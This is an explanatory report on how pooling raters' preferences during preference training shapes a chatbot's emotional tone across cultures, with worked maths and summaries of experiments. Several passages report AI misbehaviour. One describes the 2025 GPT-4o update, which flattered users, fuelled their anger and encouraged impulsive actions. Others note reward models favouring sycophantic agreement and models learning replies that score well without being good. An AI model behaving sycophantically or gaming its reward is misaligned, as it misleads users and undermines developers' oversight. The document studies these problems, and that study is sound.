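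Training magnifies the uncertainty in the pooled preference. With 1,000 independent raters, a pooled preference of 63% has a margin of error of about 3 points, and a model trained with β at 0.2 would be effusive between 88% and 96% of the time. With the equivalent of 48 independent raters, the margin is about 14 points, and the model could be effusive anywhere from 47% of the time to nearly always.

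Adding new clusters therefore helps more than adding raters to existing ones. Doubling the workforce within the same five clusters would raise the effective number only from 48 to 49. Hiring the additional 1,000 people in five new clusters would raise it to 96. But if all ten clusters belonged to group A, the developer would still learn nothing about group B.

### Could distressed raters prefer warmer replies?

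Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk focus mainly on a preference that raters might share because of their working conditions. Some data workers spend long periods reading about abuse, violence or suicide. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest that sustained strain may lead raters to favour replies that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally, mirror the user's emotion and wait before offering advice. This hypothesis is untested. The public evidence of psychological strain comes mostly from content moderation and safety labelling, and little of it covers the people who compare chatbot replies.

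If a share f of the judgements comes from strained raters, and strain raises their preference for the validating reply by δ, the pooled preference rises by f·δ. Suppose f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points. A pooled preference of 50% would become 53%, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. With β at 0.2, even this small gap would lead the model to write the validating reply 65% of the time.

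If the hypothesis is right, raters' preference for validation should grow as they see more distressing material. Trained models should show the pattern mainly in conversations about crisis, loneliness or loss, and hardly at all in answers to neutral questions. Testing the first prediction would require companies' records of individual raters. The hypothesis would be weaker if preferences stayed stable over time after controlling for changes in topics, models and instructions.

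Even if the second prediction held, the result could have other causes. Companies may deliberately make their models emotionally engaging, for example, or users may read emotion into replies that contain little of it.

The effects of working conditions could also be mistaken for the effects of culture. If raters in one country do most of the distressing work and also prefer the warmest condolences, comparing countries cannot show whether the work or the culture explains the preference. Comparing raters in the same country who have seen different amounts of distressing material would help separate the two.

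### Other ways to combine the groups

Developers can choose how much weight each group gets instead of weighting it by the number of comparisons it supplies. They could weight A and B equally, which gives a pooled preference of 55% and a model that is effusive 73% of the time. Or they could weight each group by its share of the model's users. If 70% of the raters but only 30% of the users belonged to A, the model would then be effusive 35% of the time instead of 93%. Both methods require developers to know each rater's group and assume that raters are typical of their group. If a group has only a few raters, a large weight will also magnify their personal habits.

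Another option is to train a separate reward for each group and give its members their own version of the model. A's members would then get the effusive reply about 99.6% of the time. B's members would get it about 4% of the time, even though 35% of B's choices favour it. Separate rewards therefore stop A's preferences from overriding B's, but they exaggerate the majority preference within each group. The developer would also have to know each user's group, or guess it from something like language or location.

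Groups can also overlap. Someone may be Brazilian, over 60 and a nurse, and training a separate model for every combination would soon leave too little data for each. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) developed an algorithm that trains one model to take all of a user's known groups into account. With enough data, no single fixed way of replying should be much more popular within any group than the model's own replies. The amount of data the algorithm needs grows slowly with the number of groups, but quickly as the smallest group shrinks.

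They tested it by using people's ratings of four coffees to simulate one comparison per person. For the worst-served group, the best fixed mix of coffees would have been 8% better than the algorithm's choices and 28% better than those of a method that ignored groups. Nobody has tried this with condolences, and group membership may predict which condolences people prefer better or worse than it predicts which coffee they prefer.

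#### Helping the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues aim for a single model that serves everyone. Their max-min rule trains a reward for each group of raters, then makes the model as good as possible for whichever group is doing worst. An algorithm sorts raters into groups by their pattern of choices, so the groups do not have to be known in advance. This requires data showing which choices came from the same rater, which Anthropic's public data do not include, and the resulting groups may not correspond to cultures.

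To find the group that is doing worst, the developer has to compare A's rewards with B's. But comparisons determine a reward only up to an added constant, as Shapira and colleagues note. Adding 10 to both of B's rewards would leave every prediction about B's choices unchanged, yet B would suddenly seem much better off than A. In the worked example, the max-min rule can give almost any answer, depending on where the developer sets zero:

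| Zero point | Model is effusive, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| The restrained reply scores 0 in both groups | 4% |
| Each group's less preferred reply scores 0 | 36% |
| Each group's two rewards average 0 | 50% |
| Each group's preferred reply scores 0 | 64% |
| The effusive reply scores 0 in both groups | 99.6% |

The fourth option may be the easiest to defend, because it measures how far each group falls short of what it prefers. It still assumes that one unit of reward means the same in both groups. If some of B's raters are tired and click at random, B's choices will move towards 50% and its reward gap will shrink. The max-min rule will then give the same result as if B cared less.

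*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that max-min training performs much worse when one group supplies far less data than another, which is when a minority would most need it. *MPO* (2025) reports that balancing competing rewards makes training unstable and that training several reward models takes a lot of compute.

#### Modelling the disagreement

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, keep a single model but estimate a range of scores for each reply. In one version, each reply has an average score μ and a spread σ, and the chance that reply a beats reply b is

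Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Our two replies alone cannot determine the averages and spreads, because a small difference in averages with little spread predicts the same 63% as a large difference with a lot of spread. The developer needs comparisons with other replies.

Suppose these show that the effusive reply divides people more, with a spread of 1.5 against 0.5 for the restrained one. The effusive reply's average score must then be about 0.53 higher to produce a pooled preference of 63%. A model trained on the averages will again be effusive about 93% of the time. A cautious developer could instead train on the score that each reply exceeds 90% of the time. The restrained reply then leads by 0.76, and the model will be effusive only about 2% of the time. This avoids replies that some people strongly dislike, but it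 favours the inoffensive reply even when most people would prefer a warmer one.

The method is attractive mainly because it can detect disagreement without information about who the raters are. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Differences between the replies explained 89% of the estimated variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined. A developer could run the same check on ratings of condolences. A low figure would show that something other than the replies affects the scores, but that could be culture, the instructions or carelessness.

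### When there are more than two replies

With only two replies, the one that most raters choose gets the higher reward, but this isn't guaranteed with three. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, if raters see every pair equally often, the reward model ranks replies by their average win rate against all the others, which voting theorists call the Borda count.

Suppose the developer adds a curt third reply, "Sorry to hear that." The effusive reply still beats the restrained one 63% of the time, but it beats the curt one only 60% of the time. The restrained reply beats the curt one 90% of the time. On average, the effusive reply wins 61.5% of its comparisons and the restrained one wins 63.5%, so the restrained reply gets the higher reward. With β at 0.2 and an even start, the model would be effusive about 43% of the time instead of 93%, although no rater has changed their mind about the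 original two replies. Raters who understood this could manipulate the result. For example, Helen could help the restrained reply by voting for the curt one over the effusive one, regardless of which of the two she preferred.

Sometimes no set of scores can fit the pooled preferences. For example, raters might fall into three equal groups. The first ranks effusive replies above restrained ones and restrained above practical, the second ranks restrained above practical above effusive, and the third ranks practical above effusive above restrained. Two thirds of raters then prefer effusive to restrained, two thirds restrained to practical, and two thirds practical to effusive. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong and Yu, 2026) shows that a more detailed reward model does not solve this, because distinguishing more replies also exposes more comparisons that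 no single score can rank consistently.

### What comparisons cannot show

A comparison records which reply a rater prefers, not how much it matters to them. If the effusive message is one point better for the 63% who choose it and three points worse for the 37% who do not, people would be better off on average with the restrained message. But the preference data would look the same if everyone's gain or loss were one point. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college-advice chatbot whose mostly wealthy users prefer not to read about grants for low-income students. Training on these choices would spare the wealthy majority a small annoyance but deprive poorer students of information they badly need.

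Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average satisfaction this can cost. They define distortion as the highest average satisfaction that any permitted model could achieve, divided by what the training method achieves in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users might get only half the satisfaction they could have had. The result depends on how reliably people choose the reply they value more. If κ measures this reliability, no method that sees one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

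(κ/2) · (1 + e^(−κ)) / (1 − e^(−κ))

If people choose the best possible reply over the worst 99% of the time, κ is about 4.6 and the limit is 2.34. To prove the limit, Gölz and colleagues imagined a small minority that loves one reply and a majority that slightly prefers any of the others. They balanced the groups so that every reply wins half its comparisons. The minority's favorite gives the highest average satisfaction, but nothing in the data distinguishes it from the rest.

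Standard preference training can do worse than this limit. With no pull towards the starting model, its distortion is at most the square of the limit, or about 5.5 in this example. With the pull, distortion can grow exponentially with κ. One cause is a mismatch between the replies raters compare and the replies the model can write. Suppose raters nearly always compare a or b with a third reply, c, which the starting model hardly ever produces. Most people like c best and slightly prefer a to b, while a tiny minority loves b. Both a and b usually lose to c, but the minority gives b a few more wins, so b earns a higher reward than a. Training then steers the model towards b, although nearly everyone prefers a. A developer who buys comparisons of another company's replies runs a similar risk.

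An alternative called Nash learning does reach the limit of 2.34. It looks for a mix of replies that no other permitted mix would beat in pairwise votes. This limits how far average satisfaction can fall in the worst case, but it can still leave a minority poorly served. In the two-reply example, with no pull towards the starting model, it would always choose the effusive reply, because 63% is a majority.

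These are worst cases over every possible population, so they do not show that today's chatbots give people half the satisfaction they could. Researchers would have to measure how strongly people feel about condolences to find out how much satisfaction people could be losing.

### How real training differs

The calculations above assume unlimited comparisons, a reward model that fits them as well as possible, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Shapira and colleagues make similar assumptions and acknowledge that real systems only approximate them. Reward models learn from limited data, and a language model may learn to produce replies that score well without being good.

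A real reward model also scores responses to many different prompts. If it learns from condolence messages that effusive language gets high scores, it may reward the same language when a user asks about a late parcel. The worked example leaves out this effect because it treats each prompt separately.

Developers can reduce the exaggeration by stopping training before the model reaches the optimum. Xiao and colleagues point out that this does not remove the bias, because the model is still moving towards the same target. Later safety training or hidden instructions to the model can also change its tone.

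It is also hard to tell how evenly a real model starts out split between effusive and restrained replies. When Xiao and colleagues sampled two replies from Llama-2-7B, the model often gave one of them nearly all of their combined probability. They suspect this is partly because longer texts are less probable. Even if a model is effusive half the time, a specific long effusive message may be far less likely than a specific short restrained one, because there are so many ways to be effusive. Developers can therefore estimate the starting share better by counting effusive replies in a large sample than by comparing the probabilities of two replies.

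The figure of 93% is therefore not a forecast for any particular chatbot. The evidence for the direction of the change is better, though it comes from research on sycophancy. For each of many questions, Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. They then generated several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. As they increased the number of replies to choose from, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher, and less common on the others.

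## What happened when models were trained on different groups' feedback?

In theory, a model trained on one group's feedback should move towards that group's preferences. Few researchers have tested this by training models, and no published experiment seems to have tested it for emotional tone with raters from distant cultures. In the closest study, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on ratings from women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants.

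### Ratings from 1,095 people

Ali and colleagues recruited 563 people in the United States, 525 in Germany and seven who did not give a country. Each person rated five replies, drawn at random from a pool of 1,761, for toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, sensitivity and emotional awareness. This produced 27,375 ratings, or 5,475 for each dimension, and about three people rated each reply.

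The instructions defined emotional awareness as the ability to "correctly identify and consider the user's emotions". Participants rated on a five-point scale how much they agreed that a reply showed it. Emotional awareness is related to warmth, but participants were judging how well the reply handled the user's feelings rather than what emotion it expressed.

All the prompts concerned gender, and many came from collections designed to provoke bad answers. One prompt asks why Australian women are so aggressive and stupid, and the reply agrees that they are. The replies all came from Wizard-Vicuna-7B-Uncensored, a small open model without safety filtering. To vary the replies, the researchers sometimes told the model to answer as an empathetic person, a Republican voter or a believer in patriarchy. German participants read translations.

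Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants of giving a better rating for emotional awareness, and conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals. If half of White participants agreed that a reply was emotionally aware, about 59% of Black participants would.

Country had no significant effect on any of the five dimensions. For emotional awareness, the published figures imply that if half of the Americans agreed, between 48% and 56% of the Germans would. That rules out a large difference between the two countries for these replies. It is weak evidence about condolences, where Koopman-Holm and colleagues found that Americans and Germans disagreed. Ali and colleagues did not train separate models on American and German ratings, so the experiment provides no direct evidence on whether the raters' country affects the trained model.

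### A reversal in the trained models

The researchers used direct preference optimisation to train separate copies of seven open models (1 to 14 billion parameters) on each group's ratings. Both groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, then judged the trained models' replies.

| Groups compared | Difference in people's ratings | Difference between the trained models |
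|---|---|---|
| Black and White | Black participants saw more emotional awareness (odds 44% higher) | Models trained on White feedback scored 0.046 higher for emotional awareness |
| Conservative and liberal | Conservatives saw more emotional awareness (odds 27% higher) | Models trained on liberal feedback scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness |
| Men and women | Men saw less toxicity (odds 18% lower) | Models trained on women's feedback scored 0.035 lower for toxicity |

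In all three comparisons, GPT-4o-mini gave the better score to the model trained on the stricter group's feedback. The first two rows alone look like a reversal, because models trained on feedback from the groups that saw more emotional awareness showed less of it.

GPT-4o-mini gave each reply either 0 or 1 for emotional awareness, so a difference of 0.046 means it counted about five more replies in every hundred as emotionally aware. Training on everyone's emotional-awareness ratings raised the score by 0.083 over the untrained models, so the gaps between groups are more than half as large as the effect of training.

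Training on toxicity ratings alone raised emotional awareness by 0.068, which was not significantly less than 0.083. This suggests that much of what the models learned about emotional awareness was to stop being offensive. Choosing between an insulting reply and a decent one is very different from choosing between Rosa's effusive condolences and Helen's restrained ones.

### Why would higher ratings lead to lower scores?

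The reversal is compatible with the training method. Direct preference optimisation trains a model on which of two replies is better, and Ali and colleagues labelled the higher-rated reply "accept" and the lower-rated one "reject". A group could therefore rate everything generously and still prefer the same replies as a stricter group. Ali and colleagues attribute the differences between models to fundamental differences in how groups evaluate emotional quality, but they did not test this against other explanations. The explanations below are inferences from the published design and results.

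#### Lenient ratings

Generous raters might give a model less contrast to learn from, because they score both good and poor replies highly, but the effect is small in a simplified example with yes-or-no ratings. Suppose 70% of White raters would call a good reply emotionally aware and 30% would say the same of a poor one. If one rater judges each reply, the good reply wins 49% of the time, the poor one wins 9%, and the rest are ties. If the odds of a "yes" rise by 44% for both replies, as measured for Black raters, the shares become 77% and 38%. The good reply then wins 48% of the time and loses 9%.

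Leniency of this kind would therefore turn about two more pairs in every hundred into ties, and the good reply would still win 84% of the untied pairs. That change is too small to be a convincing explanation. Leniency would matter more if it applied mainly to poor replies, as it seemed to when Chinese participants rated the empathy of ordinary apps. The regression cannot detect such a difference because it gives each group a single number.

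Some replies may have divided opinion in this way. Of the replies that participants rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8% as toxic. If Black or conservative raters did this more often, GPT-4o-mini would mark down more of the replies they preferred. The researchers reported this figure only for all participants combined.

#### Inconsistent ratings

A model would also learn less from noisier ratings. Each person saw only five of the 1,761 replies, so different people probably rated the two replies in most training pairs. A reply could then be marked as the better one just because a more generous person rated it.

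Ali and colleagues reported agreement within groups only for toxicity, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Liberals agreed slightly more than conservatives (0.39 against 0.33), which fits the noise explanation. But Black participants agreed more than White participants (0.44 against 0.35), so if noise were the cause, the result for ethnicity should have been the opposite, unless agreement about emotional awareness followed a different pattern.

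These figures are low for every group. A model trained on "White feedback" learned from people who often disagreed with each other, and its behaviour may not suit any particular White user especially well.

#### The judge's standard

GPT-4o-mini, the judge, may share the standards of White and liberal raters. If Black raters recognise emotional awareness in phrasing where GPT-4o-mini does not, a model that had learned their preferences perfectly would still lose points. In all three comparisons, the model trained on the stricter group's feedback scored higher, as we would expect if the judge were also strict.

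The researchers checked the judge by having two human experts assess 50 replies, and found 85% agreement across the two dimensions. The remaining 15% could easily produce a gap of five percentage points if the judge's mistakes favour one group's preferred style. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) supports the general hypothesis that models aligned to one set of preferences are unfit to judge by another, but its evidence comes from patterns inside models rather than from comparing judges of different backgrounds.

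#### An unlucky sample

The result is less well replicated than the use of seven models suggests, because all seven learned from the same two small sets of ratings. Only 138 participants were Black, so they gave at most 690 ratings for emotional awareness, and the researchers used an equal number from White participants. If the White set happened to contain clearer contrasts between good and poor replies, every model would have done better when trained on it.

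The p-value of 0.001 for this comparison accounts for differences between models, but not for chance in which people rated which replies. The researchers could estimate the effect of chance by randomly splitting the White raters into two halves, training a model on each half, and measuring how much the two models differ. If models trained on random halves often differ by 0.046, the comparison between Black and White raters is not evidence of an effect of ethnicity.

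The judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the sample seem more likely causes than leniency. An easy test of the judge would be to ask new Black and White participants which trained model's replies they find more emotionally aware. If each group chose the model trained on its own group's feedback, the "lower" emotional awareness would mostly come from GPT-4o-mini's standard.

### Does it help to keep disagreement?

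When several people rate the same reply, a developer can keep every rating or combine them before training. Ali and colleagues tested five ways to handle the ratings, but only on toxicity. The table shows how much each method changed toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with no training.

| How the researchers combined ratings | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
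| Took the majority rating | −0.158 |
| Picked one person's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only replies on which everyone agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information and should not be treated as noise. However, the amount of data could also explain the difference, especially for the last row. Participants disagreed on roughly 85% of replies, so requiring full agreement would have left only around 260 of the 1,761.

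The number of ratings cannot explain everything, however, because averaging worked much better than majority voting even though both leave one rating per reply. With about three raters and five possible answers, there will often be no majority, and the researchers broke ties at random. That would explain why majority voting did hardly better than picking one person's rating. An average preserves the difference between a reply that everyone finds slightly toxic and one that a single person finds extremely toxic.

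The same methods might rank differently for emotional awareness. Most people would agree that a less toxic model is an improvement, but they disagree about whether a more effusive one is. Better averaging cannot solve this problem. Including both Rosa's and Helen's ratings in the training data preserves their disagreement, but the model still has to write one reply or the other.

### Training on native speakers' preferences

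The evidence about raters from more distant cultures concerns cultural knowledge rather than emotion. For *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) collected 3,490 questions about culture in Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, with about 31,700 answers. Native speakers scored the answers from 1 to 10 for how well they met local expectations. The researchers then trained four models to prefer the highest-scored answer to each question over the lowest-scored one.

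GPT-4o scored each model's answers by comparing them with answers approved by people, again on a scale from 1 to 10. Its scores correlated at 0.93 with those of native speakers.

| Model | Chinese, before and after | Arabic, before and after | Japanese, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 6.49 → 6.89 | 5.33 → 5.84 | 5.09 → 5.28 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 3.78 → 4.88 | 3.30 → 3.86 | 2.63 → 3.11 |
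| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.28 → 7.61 | 4.61 → 5.06 | 3.78 → 3.97 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.53 → 3.61 | 2.11 → 2.38 | 2.34 → 2.35 |

Every average rose, though some only barely. In nearly every comparison, the native speakers' preferences helped more than general-purpose preference data, even when the general data set was several times larger. So feedback from a small number of people with the right background can change a model in the intended direction.

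The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Training on the same Chinese preferences improved Llama by 1.10 points and Mistral by 0.08. Guo and colleagues suggest that a model needs some basic knowledge of a culture before preference training can help. If this also holds for emotion, preference training could help a model that can already write a good restrained condolence in Japanese but seldom does.

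CARE is weaker evidence about emotional tone than these results might suggest. Its questions cover local foods and festivals, proverbs, everyday knowledge, opinions and social norms. Raters agreed closely (0.84 to 0.92, compared with 0.33 to 0.44 for toxicity on the same type of measure), probably because many of the questions have answers that most locals would accept. We expect raters would agree far less about whether a condolence is too effusive.

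The main pool also had only two Chinese, two Arab and five Japanese raters, who had helped choose and write the questions. With so few raters, a preference shared by two people could easily be mistaken for a cultural one.

Guo and colleagues compared training on questions about a rater's own culture with training on questions about foreign ones, and found that a mixture worked best, but they kept the raters' backgrounds the same. To show that the raters' culture makes the difference, they would have needed to have Japanese and Arab raters judge the same answers, and then train a separate model on each group's judgements.

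### A Chinese model that preferred big smiles

Researchers who cannot see who rated a commercial model's replies might try to guess its emotional character from the country where it was made. Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, tested this with American and Chinese models. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 for tasks involving text or image interpretation, and the same companies' DALL-E 3 and iRAG-1.0 for drawing. They prompted each model 100 times in English and 100 times in Chinese for each task.

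In one task, the models saw pairs of faces with bigger and smaller smiles and chose which they would "rather be". In earlier research with people, Americans were more likely than East Asians to choose the bigger smile. The models showed the opposite pattern, with the Chinese model ERNIE choosing it 78% of the time and the American model GPT-4o 60%.

The models' drawings followed the human pattern. When asked to draw itself succeeding at an important goal, the American model produced 113 excited images and two calm ones, while the Chinese model produced 79 excited and 41 calm. A researcher who tested only drawing would have concluded that models reflect the culture of the country they come from, but testing only smiles would have led to the opposite conclusion.

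On Jeanne Tsai's questionnaire about ideal emotions, ERNIE rated excitement higher than GPT-4o did (4.65 against 4.00 out of 5), but it also rated calm higher. When ERNIE was prompted in English, its average rating for calm states was 5, the maximum, in all 100 runs. If a person answered this way, we would suspect a habit of giving high scores. Hu and colleagues describe something similar as a "service persona", a uniformly positive assistant style that hides any underlying cultural pattern.

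Comparing calm with excitement reduces the effect of such a habit, as it does for people. By this measure, the language of the prompt had an effect in the same direction as Tsai's findings. Averaged over both models, calm scored 0.60 higher than excitement in Chinese (4.72 against 4.12) and 0.41 higher in English (4.93 against 4.52). But calm scored so close to the maximum in English that the gap had little room to grow, so the difference between the languages may be an artefact of the scale.

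Hu and colleagues attribute the service persona to preference training. This is plausible but untested, because they did not compare the same model before and after that training. They also used one wording for each task, had AI models score the drawings and open-ended answers, and did not check those scores against human scores.

#### Why origin is a poor guide

The most basic problem is that the comparison uses only one model per country. GPT-4o and ERNIE differ in size, training data and company policy, and any of these could explain the gap in their preference for smiles. Two American models might differ just as much. Researchers would need several models from each country to estimate the effect of origin, and the models would have to vary less within countries than between them.

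There are also good reasons to expect a weak connection. Developers everywhere train on much of the same web text, some of it written by other models. An American company may hire raters in Kenya or India and instruct them to reward a particular tone, whatever their own taste. A Chinese company may aim for the same cheerful helpfulness as its American competitors. A model's country of origin is therefore weak evidence of whose feedback shaped it.

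Even the smile result shows only what a model chooses when asked to imagine being someone, not how ERNIE responds to a user whose father has died. To find that out, researchers would have to collect such responses and ask people to judge them.

### When user feedback changed ChatGPT's tone

Feedback also comes from sources other than paid raters. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions on April 27 to reduce the problem and began restoring the previous version the next day.

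The GPT‑4o update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this signal, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. It also notes that user feedback can favour agreeable replies. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

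This is the best-documented case of feedback contributing to a change in the tone of a widely used model, but it was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and it described its explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish results for a version trained without the thumbs-up data, so we do not know how much of the change that data caused.

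Before OpenAI released the update, its standard evaluations looked good, and a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive signals from users. People can evidently like individual replies from a model even if its developer later decides that the model's overall manner is unacceptable.

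Neither statement breaks the feedback down by country, language or culture. OpenAI mentions 500 million weekly users "across every culture and context", but not which of them gave thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. If Americans rated replies more often than Indonesians did, American preferences would have had more influence than the number of American users suggests. A test that reported only overall satisfaction could also have missed a country where people disliked the new tone. OpenAI's account doesn't show that either happened, but the company could find out if it recorded each rater's country.

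### The missing experiment

To find out whether cultural differences between raters change a model's emotional character, researchers would need to have raters in two countries judge the same replies, train a copy of the same starting model on each country's judgements, and then have people from both countries judge the resulting models. Earlier studies have included each of these steps, but no published study seems to combine them.

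Mexico and Spain would be a practical first pair because people in both could read the same replies in Spanish, so translation could not cause a difference between their ratings. But the two cultures may be too similar to differ much in their ratings. For a more distant pair, such as Brazil and Japan, the researchers could translate the replies for raters but train the model on the original text, so that the training data differed only in the raters' judgements. Bilingual readers would have to check that the translations kept the same tone.

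The prompts should include good news, bereavement and routine requests. The replies to each prompt should contain the same information but range from curt to effusive, because Zhang and colleagues found that people's disagreements cannot show up in preference data if the replies are too similar. Raters would choose the reply they prefer and, for some prompts, also say how much warmth each reply expresses and how much would be appropriate. These questions would help separate differences in how raters read warmth from differences in how much they consider appropriate.

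The two pools should be similar in age, gender and education, supply the same number of comparisons, and include people from more than one rating company. The researchers should train both models with identical settings, since a weaker penalty for departing from the starting model can exaggerate a small difference. They should also split each pool at random and train a model on each half, to see how much two models differ when culture is not the reason.

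Finally, new participants in both countries would compare replies from the two models without knowing which was which. If M is the share of judgements in Mexico that favour the model trained on Mexican feedback, and S is the share in Spain that favour that same model, then

effect of matching the raters' culture = M − S

If M is 60% and S is 40%, each country prefers its own model, and the effect is 20 percentage points. If M is 70% and S is 68%, the Mexican-trained model is better, perhaps because the Mexican raters were more careful, and culture has almost no effect. A single AI judge could not distinguish between these cases, because it would give only one verdict.

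The final test would need only about 390 independent judgements in each country to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 10 points, such as 55% against 45%. It would need more if each person judged several pairs.

Researchers should also ask the new participants how warm and sincere each reply sounds. If people in both countries agree that the model trained on Mexican feedback is warmer, but only those in Mexico prefer it, that would suggest a difference in norms had survived training. If they disagree about which model sounds warmer, the raters' different readings of emotion may have carried over into the models. If neither group can tell the models apart, either the raters disagreed too little or the training was too light to change how warm or sincere the model sounds.

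## Is one emotional character defensible for everyone?

If the missing experiment showed that feedback from Mexican and Spanish raters produces noticeably different chatbots, a developer would have to decide which one to release, and to whom. It could train a single emotional character for all its users. It could keep a set of commitments constant, such as taking a user's grief seriously, and vary how the model expresses them. It could also train a separate character for each culture, or let each user choose.

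### The case for a single character

If a chatbot has the same character in both languages, someone who uses it in English at work and in Portuguese at home has to learn its habits only once. Once she knows that it never says much about feelings, she is less likely to mistake its brevity for indifference when her father dies. This helps only if the character also stays the same over time, and developers keep changing it. In February 2026, OpenAI gave one ChatGPT model, GPT-5.2 Instant, a more measured tone, and three days later it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

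Outsiders can also hold a developer to one published standard more easily than to thirty. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, as the clear public framework that widely used AI needs. If ChatGPT had national versions, a Nigerian user who found it callous would struggle to tell whether this was a fault or the intended Nigerian setting. But models may not meet a published standard. *SpecEval* (2025), which tests models against their developers' published rules, notes significant gaps and counts empathy among the more subjective traits.

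A single character is not clearly easier to test than separate national versions. Suppose a developer wants ten raters in each of 20 countries to judge the tone of 200 replies. With 20 national versions, that takes 40,000 judgements. One version takes just as many, because the developer still needs to know how the replies sound in each country. The developer saves effort only on tests that do not depend on the reader, such as whether medical advice is correct, which it could run once instead of 20 times.

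The argument from honesty is stronger. If a developer softened bad news for users in one country, those users would get a less accurate picture of their health or their business than users elsewhere, and would probably never find out. A developer also could not honestly tell Chinese users that its model has feelings and American users that it does not, even though most Chinese participants in the survey by Ge and colleagues wanted an AI with feelings and most European Americans did not.

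OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025) has a related example in which a sad user asks how the chatbot is doing. OpenAI rejects a reply claiming that the model feels down too, because that would be pretending to have feelings. It also rejects a flat statement that the model has no feelings, because that would be unnatural and lack empathy. The reply it approves turns the conversation back to the user.

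Honesty requires giving everyone the same facts, but a developer could do that in different tones. The argument from honesty therefore supports shared commitments as much as it supports a single character.

### Who has to adapt?

A model with a single character still has to express it in particular words and a tone of voice, which some people will misread. Canadian listeners recognised strongly expressed happiness about half as often in Mandarin as in English. A voice assistant that sounds cheerful to listeners in Toronto might sound neutral to listeners in Chengdu.

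A defender of the single character could reply that users would learn its emotional conventions, as many people outside the United States have learned those of American films. That is plausible, but if the chatbot sounds Californian, users in Jakarta will have to learn conventions that users in California already know. Minorities already do more of this kind of learning, judging by the better accuracy that Elfenbein and Ambady found among them. People who let a chatbot draft their condolences might also start to express sympathy its way among themselves, although this is speculation.

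Whether a single character is defensible also depends on how the developer chooses it. If the developer pools its raters' choices, the largest group has the most influence, and training can exaggerate that group's preference. The developer could instead reweight the groups or write down a target by hand. Either would reduce the largest group's influence, but the weights or target may still reflect the culture of the people who choose them.

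Another possible reply is that anyone who dislikes the tone can ask for a different one. That helps a user who finds a chatbot gushing and knows that it can change, but not a mourner who takes a restrained response for indifference and closes the window.

### A separate character for each culture

Communities share mourning customs, and someone whose father has just died should not have to explain them to a machine or adjust its settings. If people in each country wrote and tested their own version, developers elsewhere would not have to guess what suits them, and users would not have to learn another country's conventions to get sympathy. A hospital in Osaka, for example, could ask its own nurses and bereaved families what a caring reply looks like.

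Whether this serves individuals well depends on how accurately culture predicts what they want. Tsai and colleagues found that European Americans valued excitement more than East Asians did, by 0.32 standard deviations. Suppose a developer gave every European American an excited chatbot and every East Asian a calm one. If we assume that people want from a chatbot what they want to feel, and draw the line between the two types halfway between the group averages, then

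share of users with the right version = Φ(0.32 / 2) ≈ 56%

where Φ again converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. Tossing a coin for each user would get 50% right.

Culture predicts some other preferences much better. If the Chinese participants in the survey by Ge and colleagues were given an AI "with feelings" and the European Americans one without, about 79% of all these participants would get the kind they wanted. But no developer can honestly switch on feelings for one country. Before building a cultural version, a developer should work out what percentage of users it would match on each trait, and may find that few traits justify the effort.

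A cultural version can also become a stereotype as people change, as European Americans did when they came to value calm more. A developer can correct outdated averages by repeating its surveys. It is harder to choose a version for a Brazilian nurse who works in Tokyo and writes to the chatbot in English, because the versions for Brazilians, for people in Japan and for English speakers might each suit her.

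### Letting each user choose

People in the same culture differ a great deal, so asking the user seems natural. The Brazilian nurse can pick whatever suits her, and nobody has to infer anything from her name, language or location. Listeners in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues usually preferred the voice settings they had chosen themselves to the researchers' baseline.

Even if users can choose the model's emotional character, developers still have to set a default, and many people will probably never open the settings. Those people will all get the same character. The labels on the settings are also a problem. Mexican and American students described compassion somewhat differently, so a button marked "compassionate" could disappoint some of the people who choose it. Developers could avoid this by letting people choose between sample replies.

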